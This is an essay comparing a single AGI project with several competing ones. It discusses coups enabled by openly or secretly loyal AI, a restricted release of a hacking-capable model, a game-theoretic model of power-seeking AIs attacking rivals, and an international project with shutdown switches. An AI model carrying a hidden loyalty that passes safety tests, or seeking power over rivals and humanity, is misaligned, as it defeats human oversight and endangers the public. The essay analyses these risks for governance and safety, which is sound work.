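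The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether regulating AI companies can replace merging them. The White House accord on AI safety is voluntary, and companies announced only short delays. But in June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models, which shows it can stop a company without merging it with others.

Some people support merging AI projects because they expect rising costs to leave only one anyway. Hadshar and Davidson disagree, arguing that if training AGI costs $100 billion and the product earns $250 billion, two companies could each take half the revenue and still make a profit. They also argue that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

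### Using AI to seize power

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in established democracies, partly because soldiers and officials there refuse to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that a small group could stage a coup without these people if AI took over their jobs. The group wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

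In the first of the paper's three routes, AI is openly loyal to a leader. A president might insist, as head of the armed forces, that military robots obey him. In a crisis, the army might buy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. Having several rival AI companies would do little to prevent this, because the president could demand the same of every supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026 with its "any lawful use" clause. The better protections are laws and a chain of command in which no single person controls enough robots to stage a coup.

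The second route is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to pass every safety test while secretly serving him. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to one that controls an army's drones. According to the paper, this would be very difficult with current methods but easier once AI does most of the work of building AI.

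Rival companies could help detect secret loyalties in AI models. If several companies had similar abilities, each could inspect the others' models, and an army could use one company's AI to monitor another's. With only one project, nobody outside would know enough to inspect its AI properly, and the project's own inspectors would be relying on AI that might have the same secret loyalty.

Suppose an army buys a quarter of its drones from each of four manufacturers. If one manufacturer has tampered with its drones, the army can still use the other three-quarters to resist. But if all four used the same AI company's model to design their drones, that company could have tampered with all of them. The drones might also share an accidental weakness that would let a hacker take over most of them at once.

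The third route is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or political strategy. Competition protects most against this route, because defenders can use a rival's AI if it is nearly as good. However, access can also become concentrated inside a company. Its head may use a new model months before the public can, and once AI does the research, few other employees may need access. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI were improving very quickly.

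In one of the paper's scenarios, most officers get strategic advice from the same AI system because it is the best one available. Plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the army already supports their coup. Each officer then has a reason to give in, even if hardly anyone supports the plotters. An officer who consulted a separate system might find out the truth in time.

These scenarios are imagined, and most need AI or robots that no army has yet. The authors say the risk is much higher with one project than with several, but still serious with several. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

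### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

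Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The coup paper recommends much the same approach for AI that is good at hacking. But in this case, one private company decided which organisations could protect themselves first.

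The restriction was meant to give defenders a long head start. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing programs that exploit flaws. Anthropic had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to catch up, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No model had completed the test before Mythos, and ten attempts are too few to show which of the two is better at it. GPT-5.5 did better on some other hacking tasks. Willison (2026) pointed out that it was also already on general release.

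OpenAI caught up quickly because it had made a similar leap. AISI reports that both models substantially exceeded its earlier trends. The public gap between the models was at most 23 days, the time from Anthropic's announcement to AISI's report. However, Anthropic and some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. If Anthropic had been the only developer, it would have kept exclusive access until it chose to share the model or the government forced it to.

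The same competition also gave defenders less time to prepare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and were finding them faster than anyone could check and fix them. A sole developer could have kept the model restricted until more of the flaws were fixed.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5.

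To comply with a US government directive, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had only seen the method used to find minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

After the order, Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to the earlier preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its own, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let some American companies use Mythos again, and that OpenAI gave a new model only a limited release the same day.

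Competition between the two leading American companies protected a European hospital less than it seemed to, because one government could restrict both. Mythos was far less capable than the AI in the coup scenarios, which surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons and planning strategy as well as at hacking. By early June Anthropic had extended its programme to roughly 200 organisations, so no small group had exclusive access to the model.

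### Whether one AI could defeat the rest

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (Simon Goldstein) study what might happen if AIs pursued power for themselves. They call it the polarity problem: will one superintelligent AI shape the future, or will several? In their simplest model, the first AI tries to disable the second for good, and the second tries to build a defence in time. The first AI wins if:

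attack time < lag time + defence time

Attack time is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack, and defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. Lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first. The time an AI takes to become capable of fighting doesn't matter, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind the first and needs three days to build a defence. It will be safe 18 days after the first AI is ready to begin planning, so if an attack takes 30 days, both AIs survive. If the second AI is instead 60 days behind and an attack takes six days, the first AI wins easily.

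Nobody knows these three times, but a forecaster can estimate how likely each ordering of them by length is. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, the forecaster expects the lag to last months and an attack or a defence to take days, with the defence taking about half as long as the attack.

| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the first AI win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
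| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first AI is certain to win if the attack is shorter than the lag, the defence, or both. The first four rows meet this condition, so the chance that one AI prevails is at least 0.92, the sum of their probabilities. In the last two rows the attack takes longest, but the first AI still wins if the attack is shorter than the lag and the defence combined. For example, if the lag is six days and the defence takes five, a ten-day attack succeeds and a twelve-day attack fails.

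That number is illustrative and comes almost entirely from assuming that the second AI is months behind. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggests that the lag could be a few weeks. With a lag that short, the second AI might survive an attack that took a month, but not one that took six days. Having more companies helps shorten the lag, but the second AI has a chance only if the lag is shorter than the attack.

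Research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest few resources. If a system has 100 unknown flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw the attacker will use. If the defender has the resources to find and fix all 100, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that people repair AI systems' flaws in advance, to give the defence a head start.

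They also suggest limiting the AIs' resources. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The defence would be ready after 101 days, one day too late. If scarcer resources made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days, but the second AI would be safe after 126 (51 + 75).

In more complicated versions of the model, each AI decides whether an attack is worth the risk. Suppose an AI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if its chance of victory is above 60%. If it faces a single rival that it has an 80% chance of defeating, it attacks. If it faces three such rivals whose defences are unrelated, its chance of defeating them all is only 51% (0.8³), so it keeps the peace.

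More rivals give this protection only if their weaknesses differ. If all three can be defeated in the same way, the chance of victory stays at 80% and the AI attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour variety among AIs. They also think an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, since a rival might strike while the AI is preparing to attack instead of defend.

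The model leaves out a lot by assuming that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, that the AIs fight only once, and that they can't make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the last assumption by pointing out that a weaker AI could give up some of its resources in return for peace and then be attacked anyway. If AIs could make binding promises, it would be more likely that several of them survive.

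### Ten AIs with a 10% chance each

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. They suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. People might also gain influence by joining alliances, as small countries do.

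This argument assumes that the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent, and that a small aligned minority can protect humanity. The table shows how much the chance of a good outcome with ten AIs depends on these assumptions. With a single AI, that chance is 10%.

| Aligned AIs needed to protect humanity | Chance if the AIs are independent | Chance if all ten turn out alike |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 65% | 10% |
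| At least 2 of 10 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 7% | 10% |

Suppose ten companies each build an AI that has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one aligned AI is enough to protect humanity. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one AI is aligned is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the companies all train their AIs in the same way, the AIs may all be aligned or all be misaligned, and having ten is no better than having one. If there is a 60% chance that the AIs all turn out alike and a 40% chance that they turn out independently, the chance of at least one aligned AI is 32% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 65%).

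Different companies' AI systems are unlikely to fail completely independently, because the companies use similar data and methods, and tests of current models have found many shared errors. However, those tests measured wrong answers, and two models could make the same mistakes about medicine while having different aims. Nobody knows how strongly alignment failures in different systems would be correlated.

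If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned and humanity needs three aligned AIs out of ten, a single AI gives better odds than ten, even when the ten are independent. Adding more AIs doesn't solve this. With a thousand independent AIs, close to 10% will almost certainly be aligned, so humanity will almost certainly be safe if 10% is enough and almost certainly lose if it needs 30%. In the second case, a single AI would have given it a 10% chance.

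Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that many different AIs may be harder to align than many similar ones, because a method that works on one may fail on another. They also doubt that governments should encourage more AGI projects, because each additional project would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI, and harder to detect and disable such AI if somebody built it anyway.

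### What a single project could prevent

Humanity would be much safer with one AI than with many if alignment usually works but a single misaligned AI could cause a disaster, such as by releasing a deadly virus that the others could not stop. If each AI independently has a 90% chance of being aligned, a single AI would be safe 90% of the time, but ten would all be aligned only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

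Misuse is also harder to prevent when there are several projects. If ten companies can each build a model that helps a terrorist make a virus, the least careful of them determines how safe everyone is. A single project could withhold such a model for as long as necessary. This is the best argument for centralising, and its force depends on whether defences can keep up. Software companies can repair a security flaw in days once they know about it, but a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute.

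Access to dangerous AI abilities can be restricted without limiting it to one group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the abilities with several trusted parties, such as independent inspectors, government agencies and members of different political parties, and having more than one of these parties monitor how the abilities are used. Terrorists would still have no access, and a plotter inside the project would face others with equally capable tools. This works only as long as no other developer releases a similar model to the public.

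A single AI would also have no rival to go to war with. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs, even if many of those AIs were aligned. If such wars were likely enough, taking a 10% chance on one AI could be safer. They still think several AIs are the better choice, but they don't estimate how likely war would be.

Finally, a sole developer can slow down without being overtaken. This is a stronger argument for an international project than for a national one, because a national project would lose that freedom once China caught up.

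### Designs between one project and many

Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting a central project do only the basic training and safety testing. It would have to provide many private companies with models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and sell access to the public. Customers could choose among different prices and styles, and the central project would have fewer ways to influence them directly.

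The sellers' products would still share a base model, so a secret loyalty trained into it might survive in all of them. Competition among the sellers would also depend on the central project continuing to cooperate. Hadshar and Davidson warn that such rules are easier to abandon than real competition, because a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, while a sole project does so only because a policy requires it.

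Another design keeps the companies separate but requires them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable AI. The body could make them all wait, so no company would fall behind by being careful. It would also be an obvious target for capture, since anyone who controlled it could hold back one company and let a favourite go ahead.

Governments could also limit how far one company gets ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading company sell cheap access to models close to its best. Governments could also require it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Both rules would shorten the company's lead, but each sale of weights would create another copy that someone could steal.

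Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out the most detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that many countries formed in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, several of which are essential to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train the largest models outside the project without its permission.

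The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone, as these would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what rules to train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could block any major decision, but to pass one it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. One of the rules would forbid training the AI to be loyal to a single country or person, which is meant to prevent the first two routes to a coup.

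The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and suggests as an alternative that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

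These safeguards partly answer Hadshar and Davidson's question about what would stop any central project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough. A president who wanted to break the treaty would already have half the computers on American soil, so the other members would have to notice and act before the AI could help him disable their switches. Countries outside the project would have even weaker protection, because they would get a share of the profits but little say in how the AI behaved.

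The project's main benefit would be time. With a monopoly on the largest models, it could slow down as AI began to improve itself, and the author thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. The author tentatively favours the plan over private development, but has become more hesitant since first writing it. One reason is a growing belief that AI's self-improvement may be less explosive than it once seemed. Another is that companies may solve alignment for commercial reasons, because customers want AI that does what they ask.
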